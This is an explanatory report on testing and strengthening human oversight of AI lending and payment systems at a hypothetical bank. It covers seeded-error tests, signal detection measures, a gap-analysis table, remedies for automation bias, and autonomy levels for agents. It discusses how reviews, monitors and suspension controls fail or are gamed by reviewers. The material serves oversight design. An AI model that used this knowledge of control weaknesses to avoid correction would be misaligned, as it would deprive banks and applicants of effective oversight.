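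If an officer makes no false overrides, d′ and c can't be calculated, because z(0) is infinite. The usual remedy is to count half a false override, so that 0 in 800 becomes 0.5 in 800. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, which real data often don't quite fit. H and F don't depend on that assumption, so a bank should always report them alongside d′ and c.

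### More mistakes with review than without

If 5% of recommendations in Norbury's ordinary work are wrong, 1,000 cases contain 50 errors and 950 sound recommendations. At the measured rates, the officers would correct 15% of the errors, or 7.5, and override 2% of the sound recommendations, adding 19 new mistakes. The bank would therefore make 61.5 mistakes with review, compared with 50 without it.

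The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human to a decision doesn't inherently produce better outcomes. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can itself introduce errors. For example, Norbury's officers are better than chance at recognising errors, but sound recommendations are so common that even a low false override rate produces more mistakes than the officers correct.

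The override log wouldn't reveal this. Norbury's officers override 26.5 recommendations in 1,000, or 2.65%. A far better reviewer could have the same rate:

| In 1,000 cases with 50 errors | Norbury's officers | A better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 15% | 50% |
| False override rate, F | 2% | about 0.16% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.0 | about 3.0 |
| Criterion, c | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |
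| Overrides | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Errors corrected | 7.5 | 25 |
| Mistakes added | 19 | 1.5 |
| Mistakes remaining | 61.5 | 26.5 |

Raw accuracy in the test would also be misleading. The officers reached the right decision in 814 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 800 if they had accepted every recommendation, so their review seems to help. But in ordinary work, where 5% of recommendations are wrong instead of 20%, the same officers get fewer decisions right than they would by accepting everything. The general reason, as Samara explains in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, is that raw accuracy mixes sensitivity with response bias and depends on how common each kind of case is.

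### When is the review worth having?

So far the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Norbury may reasonably think that missing an error is worse than overriding a sound recommendation. Its review then does more good than harm if 7.5 times the harm from a missed error exceeds 19 times the harm from a false override. A missed error must therefore be more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a false override.

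With samples of this size, the 95% interval for that break-even ratio runs from about 1.4 to 4.6, even if the bank knows the error rate exactly. The ratio also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. It falls to 1.2 if 10% of recommendations are wrong and rises to about 6.5 if only 2% are. Review therefore becomes harder to justify if a bank improves its model but not its reviewers.

The bank also has to decide whose losses to count, since most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. A bank that counts only its own losses will find checking refusals barely worthwhile. Norbury should do the calculation separately for approvals and refusals, and state what it assumes about each.

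The officers' time is also a cost. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Pan adds that a checkpoint where reviewers rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit or accountability, but that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

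Telling the officers to override more often wouldn't solve Norbury's problem. If they lowered their criterion until they caught half of the errors, with the same sensitivity, they would also override about 15% of sound recommendations. In 1,000 cases they would correct 17.5 more errors but wrongly override about 128 more sound recommendations. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than seven times as much harm as a false override. To catch more errors with fewer false overrides, the officers need to become better at telling wrong recommendations from sound ones.

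### How to run a test without harming applicants

As in the reversal test, Norbury should plant errors only in copies of closed files. It should change the names and other identifying details in each copy and add a hidden marker that stops the software from sending a letter, contacting a credit bureau or paying out money. The marker should also keep the copy out of the data used to retrain the model. Someone outside the lending department should keep the list of test files.

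Test files can harm real applicants by lengthening the queue. Twenty files at 12 minutes each take four hours, which the bank has to add to the officers' schedule.

The officer must also have a fair chance of finding the error. In the electrician's case, the file must include a tax return showing the correct income. An officer who would normally ring the applicant needs a number that reaches a tester who knows the details of her case. Otherwise the test will underrate the officers who are best at finding information the model lacks.

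The planted errors should resemble those the bank has found through complaints and second reviews, and they should include wrongful approvals. If every planted error is an income figure four times too low, H will measure only how well officers spot that fault. The bank would do better to use several types of error and report a hit rate for each.

The proportion of errors in the queue matters too, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. If Norbury put 200 errors into a single batch of 1,000 files, officers would soon notice something odd. It could instead add 20 a month for ten months. The sound recommendations can come from real applications. If two underwriters check 84 ordinary files a month and find about four errors, the other 80 can serve as the sound cases, giving 800 over the ten months. These checks also give an estimate of the model's real error rate and allow the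 bank to remedy the errors for the affected applicants.

Norbury's other two systems need different tests. For the drafting tool, the tester could delete one debt from a memorandum about an invented borrower and see whether the officer restores it before the committee meets. Nobody approves the release agent's individual payments, so the bank has to measure how fast people react. It could put a run of wrong releases into a test copy of the log and time how long the fraud analyst takes to suspend the agent. Slow flagging needs a different repair from slow review, so it helps to divide that delay as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* does, into the time until an automated flag, the time from the flag to a person's review, and the time from the review to the remedy.

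### What happens when reviewers know about the test

Secret tests would damage trust if officers discovered them, and in some countries the bank has to consult employee representatives before it monitors staff this way. Norbury can tell officers that it runs tests without telling them which files it uses.

Officers who know that some cases contain planted errors will probably read more carefully. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task. Participants who were warned that the AI could be wrong took on less of its bias. A seeded test may therefore measure how officers perform when they expect errors, and they may perform worse in their everyday work.

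When officers know they are being tested, bad results are more trustworthy than good ones. Officers who still miss 85% of the errors are unlikely to do better when nobody is testing them. If they catch 80%, the bank has learned that they can catch errors, but not whether they usually do so in their daily work.

The override log offers a rough check. In ordinary work, the override rate should lie between F and H, because every recommendation is either right or wrong. In the month that the role mapping examined, Norbury's officers overrode 10 of 1,000 recommendations. This 1% rate is lower than the 2% rate at which they overrode sound recommendations in the test. Chance could explain this difference, but if it continued for several months, the most likely explanation would be that officers override more when they suspect a test.

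One way around the problem is to test continuously. Airports have long done this with baggage scanners, which project images of fictional weapons onto real bags. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly recommends regular exposure to seeded faults so that reviewers keep practising. Because the test is then part of the review, its results reflect how reviewers perform on an ordinary working day, for as long as the bank keeps the programme running.

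Officers can also learn to recognise the test files. A copied file may have old dates or no record of phone calls, and colleagues may warn each other. If the hit rate rises suddenly but officers spend no more time on files, the bank has reason to look for such clues. If bonuses depend on the hit rate alone, officers can earn them by overriding anything doubtful, so the bank has to count false overrides as well.

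### Comparing outcomes with and without review

A seeded test shows whether officers catch the errors the tester thought of. To learn whether review reduces harm overall, a bank can assign cases at random to two groups, review only one group and compare the results. The comparison also captures effects that don't appear in a count of overrides. For example, employees may enter data more carefully when they know an officer will read the file.

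Norbury would need about 6,200 applications in each group, roughly a year's work, to distinguish 50 mistakes in 1,000 from 61.5 with reasonable confidence. Someone would also have to establish the right answer in each case. Using repayment instead would avoid that work but bring back the problem of the refused applicants.

Dropping review for half of the applicants may also be illegal, because the decisions about them would then be solely automated. A bank can avoid this by comparing two levels of review, much as Costello and colleagues compared two levels of discretion. Norbury could give one group its usual three minutes per file and the other the full 12. This would show what the bank gains from the extra nine minutes, but not whether a three-minute review is better than none.

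The software should assign cases to the two groups at random, because an officer who could choose would probably move the doubtful ones into the group with more time. Norbury should also keep each case in its original group for the analysis, even if an officer later gave it extra attention. The bank should randomly assign officers too, with each handling only one group. An officer who reads files properly in the morning may keep doing so for the other group in the afternoon, which would make full review look less useful than it is.

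## How is a gap analysis carried out, and what does a finished one look like?

A gap analysis compares each requirement of a standard with evidence of what is done. Norbury's seeded test supplies some of that evidence. Loan officers in the test caught 15% of wrong recommendations, but the bank can't tell from this figure alone which rules it may be breaking, how serious the failure is or who has to fix it.

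The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the scope and the role of the system.
2. Choose the requirements that apply.
3. Turn each requirement into a question that evidence can answer.
4. Gather the evidence.
5. Rate the gap.
6. Name a remedy, an owner and a date.
7. Retest.

### From a scope to a list of questions

The scope should name a system, a decision and a period. Norbury might write "System B's part in loans to individuals, January to October 2026", which covers the ten months of the seeded test. If it wrote only "System B's recommendations to approve or refuse", the analysis would leave out the interest-rate bands, which the model also sets and officers can't change. The analyst takes the system's role from the role map. An officer signs every decision, so on paper a person is in the loop, but the analyst should treat that as a claim to test.

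Norbury lends in the EU, so the American rules on refusal letters don't apply. The GDPR already applies, but the AI Act's duties start in December 2027 and may not bind system B until its design changes significantly. Norbury can use those duties as a benchmark but shouldn't record a shortfall as a breach. Voluntary texts can cover what these laws leave out. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report, offers firms a menu of 12 practices and expressly sets no international standard. The analyst should note the legal status of each requirement, because a breach of the GDPR needs a faster response than a departure from a voluntary practice.

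The analyst has to go back to the list of requirements after testing the officers, because the results may change it. If the tests show that the officers' review is only nominal, the GDPR's duties for solely automated decisions also apply, including the duty to give an explanation under Article 15.

A requirement such as "appropriate human oversight" is too vague to test, but it can be turned into a question with a measure and a pass mark, such as "Do officers override at least half of the seeded errors, while overriding no more than 2% of sound recommendations?" Two people who look at the same results will give the same answer. "Does the bank have a procedure for human review?" is also testable, but it is nearly useless because anyone with the right document can answer yes.

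Norbury should give a reason for its pass mark. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and officers override 2% of the sound ones, they must catch 38% of the errors to correct as many recommendations as they wrongly override. A pass mark of 50% therefore leaves a modest margin. Norbury should also set the mark before it sees the results. The Financial Stability Board likewise thinks firms should generally set limits on a model's performance in advance instead of deciding afterwards what was adequate.

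### A control that can't work and a control that nobody carries out

Auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect errors when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as written. It operates if people do carry it out that way throughout the period under review. AS 2201, the American auditing standard on controls over financial reporting, requires auditors to test both and to consider whether the person performing the control has the necessary authority and competence. European data protection authorities look for the same two qualities in a reviewer.

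Suppose Norbury's procedure required officers to compare the income on the screen with the income in the accounting feed. Even if every officer did this every time, an error like the electrician's would get through, because the model took its figure from that feed. The control would operate exactly as designed, but the design would be useless. A procedure that required officers to check the tax return instead would be soundly designed, but it would fail in operation if they never opened the return.

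The two failures need different remedies. In the first case, supervising the officers more closely would only make them repeat a useless check. In the second, rewriting the procedure would change nothing, because the officers aren't following the existing one.

It makes sense to test the design first, by following a single application from the data feed to the decision letter and asking what a careful officer would see at each point. One file may be enough to expose a bad design, but it can't show that a good design works in practice, because the officer may have treated the next file differently.

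### Which evidence to believe

The evidence about a review ranges from the bank's own description of it to a direct test. Here it runs from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The bank intended a review | Staff may not follow it |
| Interview | Officers know the procedure | They may describe what they ought to do |
| Log | Which pages an officer opened, when, and that he signed | A signature looks the same whether or not he read the file |
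| Observation | How an officer handles ordinary cases | He may take more care while someone watches |
| Test | Whether officers catch a known error | It covers only the kinds of error in the test |

AS 2201 uses a slightly different order, with asking staff at the bottom and repeating the control at the top, but inspecting documents above observation. That order suits controls that leave a detailed record, such as a reconciliation of two accounts, because an auditor can inspect months of records but can watch for only a few hours. A loan review may leave only a signature and a time, so the analyst can learn more by watching an officer work for a morning than by inspecting those records.

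An analyst can fail a control on weak evidence but needs stronger evidence to pass one. If Norbury's policy forbade officers to consider anything outside the model's data, the analyst could record a design gap without testing anyone. But if a policy requires "careful review by a qualified officer", the officer might read every file or just click "confirm" two hundred times, so an analyst who checks only the policy text will pass the control even when oversight is nominal.

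### What 60 clean files leave open

Reading every file takes too long, so analysts draw a sample. Suppose Norbury's analyst picks 60 files at random and finds that the officer opened the proof of income in every one. Some officers may still skip it in other files. If they skip it in a share *p* of all files, a random sample of *n* files has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing no failures. For 60 files and a failure rate of 5%, that chance is about 4.6%.

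To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If all 60 files are clean, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5%. At Norbury that could still mean 50 unread applications a month. The analyst would need 300 clean files to lower the limit to 1%.

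One failure in 60 files raises the upper limit to nearly 8%, and the analyst would need 93 files with only one failure to bring it back to 5%. He should choose the sample size beforehand, because the calculation doesn't hold if he keeps adding files until the result looks acceptable. It also doesn't hold if the lending manager picks the files.

The limit applies only to the group that the analyst sampled. If 20 of the 60 files are refusals and the result is clean, the rate of problems among refusals could still be as high as about 15%, and refusals may be the group that matters most.

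Ordinary files are also a poor test of whether officers catch errors, because few contain any. At an error rate of 5%, 60 files contain about three wrong recommendations. Even if the officers caught all three, they might still miss up to 63% of errors in general. This figure comes from the full equation, because the 3/*n* shortcut fails for such a small number. The oversight rows therefore need seeded errors.

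Automated controls are easier to test. If the program treats every override alike, one test of each type of case is enough to show whether overrides change the decision letter, at least until somebody changes the program.

### A finished analysis

Norbury's analyst rates each gap as critical, serious or minor. A gap is critical if it lets seriously harmful decisions take effect and nothing else would reliably stop them. It is serious if it makes harm more likely or harder to correct, and minor if another control keeps the harm small. The rows for system B come first, in the order of thresholds, explainability and oversight, followed by one row each for the drafting tool and the release agent.

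| Requirement | Policy wording | Evidence | Gap | Severity | Remedy, owner, date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B:** performance limits set in advance (Financial Stability Board, voluntary) | "We monitor the model regularly" | Monthly reports exist, but no figure in them triggers any action | Design: no limits | Serious | Set one limit for investigation and one for suspension; chief risk officer; 31 January 2027 |
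| **B:** staff can stop the system (AI Act, Article 14, benchmark) | "The head of credit can suspend the model" | In an unannounced drill, staff needed three hours to suspend a test copy | Design: only one person has access | Minor, as staff can hold letters meanwhile | Give two deputies access; head of credit; 31 January 2027 |
| **B:** refused applicants get a usable explanation (GDPR, Article 15, binding if the decision is automated) | "Letters state the main reasons" | Outsiders read 20 letters and could tell from only four what would have changed the result | Design: letters name factors but give no figures | Serious | Add the income figure and its source; head of customer letters; 31 March 2027 |
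| **B:** reviewers can assess the output (Financial Stability Board, voluntary) | "Officers have access to the full file" | Officers opened the proof of income in 14 of 60 random files | Design and operation: the document is in another program, and officers seldom look | Critical | Show it beside the income field; lending systems manager; 31 March 2027 |
| **B:** a person takes a real part in the decision (GDPR, Article 22, binding) | "An officer reviews every recommendation" | Officers signed every file but caught 30 of 200 seeded errors (15%) and overrode 16 of 800 sound recommendations (2%) | Operation: 85% of errors get through | Critical | Retest after the changes to time and screens; head of lending; 31 August 2027 |
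| **B:** reviewers have enough support (AI Act, Article 26, benchmark) | "Officers take as long as a case needs" | Three minutes per case on average, for files that take 12 minutes to read | Design: the schedule allows a quarter of the time | Critical | Add 150 officer-hours a month; chief operating officer; 31 March 2027 |
| **B:** reviewers can change the outcome (GDPR, Article 22, binding) | "Officers may override the model" | Test overrides changed the letter but never the interest-rate band | None for the decision; design gap for the rate | Serious | Let officers change the band, with reasons; head of pricing; 30 April 2027 |
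| **A:** someone restores what a draft leaves out (Norbury's own rule) | "The officer checks the draft" | The tester deleted one debt from each of 20 invented cases, and officers restored it in five | Operation: officers check only what is there | Critical | Fill the list of debts directly from credit bureau records; head of business lending; 30 April 2027 |
| **C:** losses stay small until someone can step in (Norbury's own rule) | "The fraud team monitors the agent" | Staff suspended a faulty test copy after 25 minutes on a Tuesday, but after 62 hours over a weekend | Design: nobody watches at weekends | Critical | Suspend the agent automatically after 20 releases in a row; head of fraud; 31 December 2026 |

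An analyst who read only the policies would have found one gap for system B, the missing performance limits, and would have passed all three rows that the evidence shows to be critical.

The catch rate measures the result of the review, and the other two rows help explain it. Officers probably miss errors partly because they have too little time and don't see the proof of income. If Norbury gives them more time and a better screen and they still catch only 15%, the gap stays open. If they reach the pass mark in less than 12 minutes per file, the bank can lower the severity of the time row.

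The last two rows have no override rate because people play a different role in them. Officers have to notice what a draft leaves out, and the fraud team has to react in time. Over a 62-hour weekend, an agent that released everything would send about 260 payments totalling more than €230,000, compared with about €18,000 under the automatic limit.

Closing a gap should require the same kind of evidence that revealed it. If a test found the failure, a new procedure or training session doesn't prove that the failure has been fixed. To retest the catch rate, Norbury needs about 100 new seeded errors, mixed with sound recommendations as before. At 20 a month, this takes from April to August. If officers catch 50 of the 100, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and its lower end is just above the break-even rate of 38%. With only 30 seeded errors, the interval would be too wide to show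 whether the catch rate was above break-even.

### Published tools

Norbury doesn't have to invent its whole list of requirements, but the published tools vary in how much they offer on human oversight.

The Financial Stability Board gives the most direct help. It describes oversight as effective when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and its list of practices includes assessing whether overseers are effective. Firms can reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions and study the pattern of overrides. For generative AI and AI agents, the Board adds that firms should investigate when people consistently approve recommendations without changing them. It doesn't suggest a catch rate or a sample size.

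Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objects that the Board's types of oversight don't include a test of whether the oversight is independent of the system. In one of the Board's examples, a person steps in when the AI's output has a low confidence score, so a wrong output with a high score would never reach a person. An analyst testing a design can therefore ask whether the fault that makes a recommendation wrong could also keep the case from a reviewer. At the electrician's bank it could, because an inflated income figure can lead to an automatic approval that no officer sees.

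In Singapore, MAS led the MindForge project, in which 24 banks, insurers and other firms wrote a toolkit for managing AI risks. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes its three parts, released on 20 March 2026: a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies.

The law firm Linklaters lists the executive handbook's 17 considerations and advises firms to assess themselves against them. They cover topics such as inventories, data, suppliers, testing, monitoring and system changes, which makes them a good checklist for the whole AI programme. None of the 17 headings concerns a person reviewing an individual decision, so a bank that built its table from them alone would have no row for the catch rate. In the executive handbook, "AI oversight" refers to the responsibilities of the board and senior managers.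 The operational handbook uses the term in a similar way, judging by Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, which describes its oversight section as dealing with governance structures and roles.

A separate handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore may be more useful for the drafting tool. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, it draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI and includes a case study on extracting and summarising documents. Its accompanying spreadsheet lists specific controls and the stage at which a bank should apply each one.

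The US financial-sector framework is the most detailed of these tools. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* explains that the framework's matrix links the 230 control objectives to statements of risk, which helps an analyst explain why a row matters. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* mentions a reference guide with examples of controls and the evidence an assessor would expect. The guide could save Norbury much of the work of turning requirements into questions. Where the suggested evidence for an oversight objective is a signed procedure or a training record, Norbury should add its own test.

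### Scores, self-assessment and missing evidence

Managers often want a single score, but an average can hide a critical gap. A bank that met 229 of 230 objectives would score 99.6%, even if the one failure let most wrongful refusals through. Weighting the objectives helps only a little when there are so many. A simpler rule is to rate the overall result no better than "critical" while any critical gap remains open, and to list those gaps before any total in the report to the board.

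The people who rate the gaps may have reasons to find few. Whoever set the officers' workload shouldn't rate the row on time per case. The Financial Stability Board suggests that the staff who monitor a system should not have helped design or develop it, and the same reasoning applies to a gap analysis. Norbury could also give its internal auditors the raw evidence for a few rows, without the original ratings, and check whether their ratings match.

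A firm can misjudge its own maturity before it rates a single row. FTI Consulting points out that the US framework gives no guidance on how a firm should classify its maturity, and that a firm which rates itself too low will miss essential controls. Norbury, for example, has only three AI systems and could sincerely call itself a beginner, although one of them effectively decides who gets a loan.

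Suppliers may also withhold evidence the bank needs. They tend to decline requests for details of their training data, for reasons such as commercial sensitivity, according to Fintech News Singapore's report on the MindForge operational handbook. The handbook includes an "AI Card", a form on which a supplier describes the model, its intended use and limitations, its training data and how the bank can monitor it. If the answers are incomplete, the bank can test the product itself or ask for an independent auditor's confirmation. It may also accept an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. An indemnity pays the bank after something has gone wrong but gives the analyst no information about the model, so it shouldn't count as closing a gap.

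The Financial Stability Board lists closer human oversight, at least for a time, among the controls that can compensate when a supplier doesn't provide information. That would work poorly at Norbury, where the officers miss 85% of the errors in the work they already review. A bank should rely on closer oversight only after it has measured how well its reviewers catch errors. Otherwise it may have to restrict the product or give it up. Under Singapore's final guidelines, The Business Times reports, a firm should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a third party's AI if it can't bring the risks within its risk appetite.

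When a supplier refuses to answer, the analyst should write "no evidence" in the table and count the row as a gap, because "not applicable" would make the refusal look like a pass. Refusals mostly affect the rows on thresholds and explanations. The bank can measure the catch rate and the time per case from its own staff and records, so a supplier's refusal doesn't justify leaving those cells empty.

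A bank can satisfy some standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, without showing that its reviewers catch errors, so an analysis that follows one faithfully may find no gap. The only way round this is to add rows that no outside text requires, as Norbury did for its drafting tool and release agent. The analyst should mark these rows as the bank's own rules and record the reason for each, or a later reviewer may delete them for having no legal source.

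## How can the gaps be closed, and when is human review the wrong control?

Norbury's gap analysis found five critical gaps. Before spending money on its reviewers, the bank should ask which of the errors they miss need human review. The fault in the electrician's file was a mismatch between two income figures. A short program could compare those figures in every application and hold back any recommendation where they differ by more than, say, 20%. People are more useful for catching faults that nobody has written a rule for, and for finding out things that aren't in the file.

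The remedies below address those remaining faults. Norbury's officers now spend about 50 hours a month reviewing 1,000 applications, or three minutes on each.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

If an officer has to record his own judgement before he sees the model's score, the score can't anchor him. He also has to open the file to have anything to record.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a bank that uses them should expect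 complaints. In a simulated court task, Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that wrong AI advice reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before judging the case themselves than when they saw it afterwards.

Other results are less encouraging. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded provisional findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment with physicians mentioned earlier found no benefit. Deciding first may therefore make reviewers more willing to disagree with the AI without making them better at telling when they should. That would be bad for Norbury, where officers already add more mistakes than they correct.

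Independent judgements also take longer because reviewers have to read each file properly. Making 1,000 of them would take 200 hours a month instead of 50.

### Reasons for agreeing

Norbury requires officers to write a note and get a supervisor's approval when they override the model, but only to click when they agree with it. It can reduce this difference in effort by making overrides easier and agreement more demanding.

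To make agreement take some work, the bank could have the officer type the yearly income from the applicant's proof of income before the "confirm" button becomes active. At 30 seconds a case, this adds about eight hours a month. A compulsory text box would take longer, and officers would probably just write "Financials reviewed". To make disagreement easier, the bank could stop requiring a supervisor to approve overrides and check a sample of them afterwards, but keep the written note to guard against favouritism.

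The evidence for this remedy is indirect. People in the annotation experiment corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, which suggests that removing that extra effort would help. But nobody appears to have compared loan officers who must justify agreement with officers who don't have to.

### Time, information and permission to disagree

A caseload cap can give officers time to read each file properly. At 12 minutes a file, an officer with two hours a day for reviews can review ten. Norbury's six officers could read 60 files a day, more than the 50 or so that arrive.

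The cap needs a rule for the eleventh file on a busy day. Holding it until morning delays the applicant, but sending the decision out unread means the time of day determines which applicants get a reviewer. At Wells Fargo, managers responded to the backlog by telling staff to go back to signing without reading, so the software should enforce the cap so that a busy manager can't quietly waive it. More time alone may not be enough, since time pressure didn't change how often automation bias occurred in the tumour experiment.

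Information from outside the model is the best-supported remedy here, because discretion helped in the lending experiments when it drew on such information. For Norbury, this means showing the tax return beside the income field, which is mostly a one-off software cost, and letting officers ring applicants. A ten-minute call on every fourth file would take about 42 hours a month. Calls can reveal things that should play no part in a lending decision, such as an accent, so officers should record what they learned and how it changed their view.

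An officer who has enough time and information still needs to be able to disagree with the model without being punished. Suppose he approves 20 applicants whom the model rejected, each with a true default risk of 5%. The chance that at least one of them defaults is 64%. A manager who reprimands him after any default will usually be punishing good work, and the officer will learn to stop overriding the model. The manager should judge each override by what the officer could have known at the time. The same protection should cover an officer who refuses to sign because he hasn't had time to read the file. Several of the foreclosure signers might have refused for that reason if they had been allowed to.

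### Checking the agreements

A bank that wants to find missed errors has to check the cases where officers agreed with the AI as well as those where they overrode it. Norbury's underwriters already do this when they re-decide 84 ordinary files a month for its seeded test, which takes about 34 hours. Of the about four errors they find, the officers will have missed three or four.

Showing the officer each missed error within a few days lets him learn of wrongful refusals, which lenders normally don't find out about. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback kept them alert when targets became rare again. The sessions made people more willing to report a target without improving their ability to see one. Norbury could apply this by running a half-hour batch of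 seeded files each week, as long as it also counts false overrides.

### What explanations do to reviewers

Banks often buy explanation software to help reviewers catch more errors. The experiments suggest that its effect depends on whether the explanation gives people something they can check.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices in a series of experiments. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

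Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had a more favourable result in five studies, in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to verify. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both its right and its wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong ones when the model also gave sources.

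None of these tasks involved lending, but the results still support replacing "Main reason: low income" on the officer's screen with a line he can check, such as "€11,000, accounting feed, July to September". Norbury's drafting tool could similarly link each debt in a memorandum to the credit bureau's record. A reviewer could then catch an invented debt, but not one the tool left out, because there would be no link to check.

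Explanations also take time to read. One that needs a minute uses up a third of an officer's three minutes.

### Reading a quarter of the files

Norbury could use the same 50 hours to review only the 250 applications for which the scoring model's output is least certain. Officers would then have 12 minutes for each, and the other 750 decisions would go out without an officer reading them.

Suppose that, with 12 minutes and better screens, the officers meet the pass mark in the gap analysis by catching half of the errors they see and wrongly overriding 2% of sound recommendations. As before, 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the result depends on where those 50 are.

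| Where the errors are | Errors in the 250 files | Errors corrected | Mistakes added | Mistakes remaining in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly where the model is uncertain | 40 | 20 | 4.2 | 34.2 |
| Spread evenly | 12.5 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 48.5 |
| Mostly where the model is confident | 5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 52.4 |

If the errors cluster, Norbury's mistakes fall from 61.5 a month to about 34 with no new staff. At the same rates, giving all 1,000 files 12 minutes each would still leave 44 mistakes, because officers would wrongly override some of the many sound recommendations among the confident cases. Officers may also stay more alert when 16% of the files they review contain an error instead of 5%.

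If the model is confidently wrong, selective review is slightly worse than no review. The break-even point is about ten errors in the 250 files.

Faulty data tend to produce confident errors, because a model that treats a quarter's income as a year's has no signal that the figure is wrong. The electrician's 9% was close enough to her bank's 8% cutoff that an officer might have read her file, but at 20% she would have been refused without review.

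Norbury can use its own records to find out which row of the table it is in. After ten months, its underwriters have checked 840 random files and found about 42 errors, so the analyst can look up how certain the model was about each. If only a quarter of the errors fall in the least certain quarter of files, the model's certainty doesn't help predict its errors, and the bank should select files some other way. Even if the errors do cluster in the least certain files, the underwriters need to keep sampling the confident cases, because a new fault in a data feed could cause errors there at any time.

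Selection for review should also account for how much harm an error would cause, including harm to the applicant. A recommendation with a 20% chance of being wrong, where an error would cause €1,000 of harm, has an expected harm of €200. One with a 4% chance of being wrong, where an error would cause €10,000 of harm, has an expected harm of €400, so the officer should read that file first even though the model is more certain about it.

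Medicine offers the best evidence that selecting cases for extra human review can work. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, first reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, software scored the mammograms of half of the roughly 80,000 women for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading. But at least one radiologist read every image, and a wrongful refusal in finance, unlike a missed cancer, doesn't usually come to light later.

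After another experiment with radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that it is usually better to give a case either to the AI alone or to a person who hasn't seen the AI's prediction than to a person who has. If that holds in lending, Norbury's officers should decide the 250 uncertain files without seeing the recommendation, which they now have time to do. The car-loan experiment is a reason for caution, because its underwriters did worst on the risky and complex loans. Sending the uncertain files to officers makes sense only if the officers can find out something new about them.

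Reviewers may also prefer checking selected files to checking everything. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants felt better about ensuring that borderline answers got fair marks than about checking every answer. Some also liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, so the software should pick the files instead of the reviewers.

Under selective review in the EU, the 750 unread decisions fall under Article 22 and its duties. They arguably do already, because the catch rate is 15%.

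### Actions too fast to approve

None of this helps with the release agent, because an instant payment goes out before anyone can review it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and change the system. For the release agent, software has to do the real-time oversight within limits that people set, and people can do the systemic oversight.

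Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a way to state such limits so that someone can test them. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. A bank would claim that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. They define five levels:

| Level | What the agent does | An example from the paper |
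|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests; a person does the work | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Assists with one action at a time, each started by a person | Drafts an email that a manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out several steps; a person approves each material action | Fills in a loan application but pauses before writing to any system |
| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates others |
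| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | Accepts or declines card payments in milliseconds |

Each claim can be tested. A bank that places an agent at T2 has to show that people really approve its actions, and the claim fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". By that standard, an agent whose operator clicks "approve" on everything is closer to T4, but without T4's protections. At T3, the risk is in the handoff, because the person has to take over a case they haven't been following. At T4, the bank must block forbidden actions in software, because a written prohibition won't stop the agent, and the system needs a tested safe state to fall back on.

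A claim lapses after a set period or a material change, such as a new model version or wider permissions. The paper is a working draft and reports no results from banks. Three of its six writers work at MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation that would have a natural role in running the scheme. The scheme's claims cover only whether the agent stays within bounds, so an agent could pass while treating customers unfairly.

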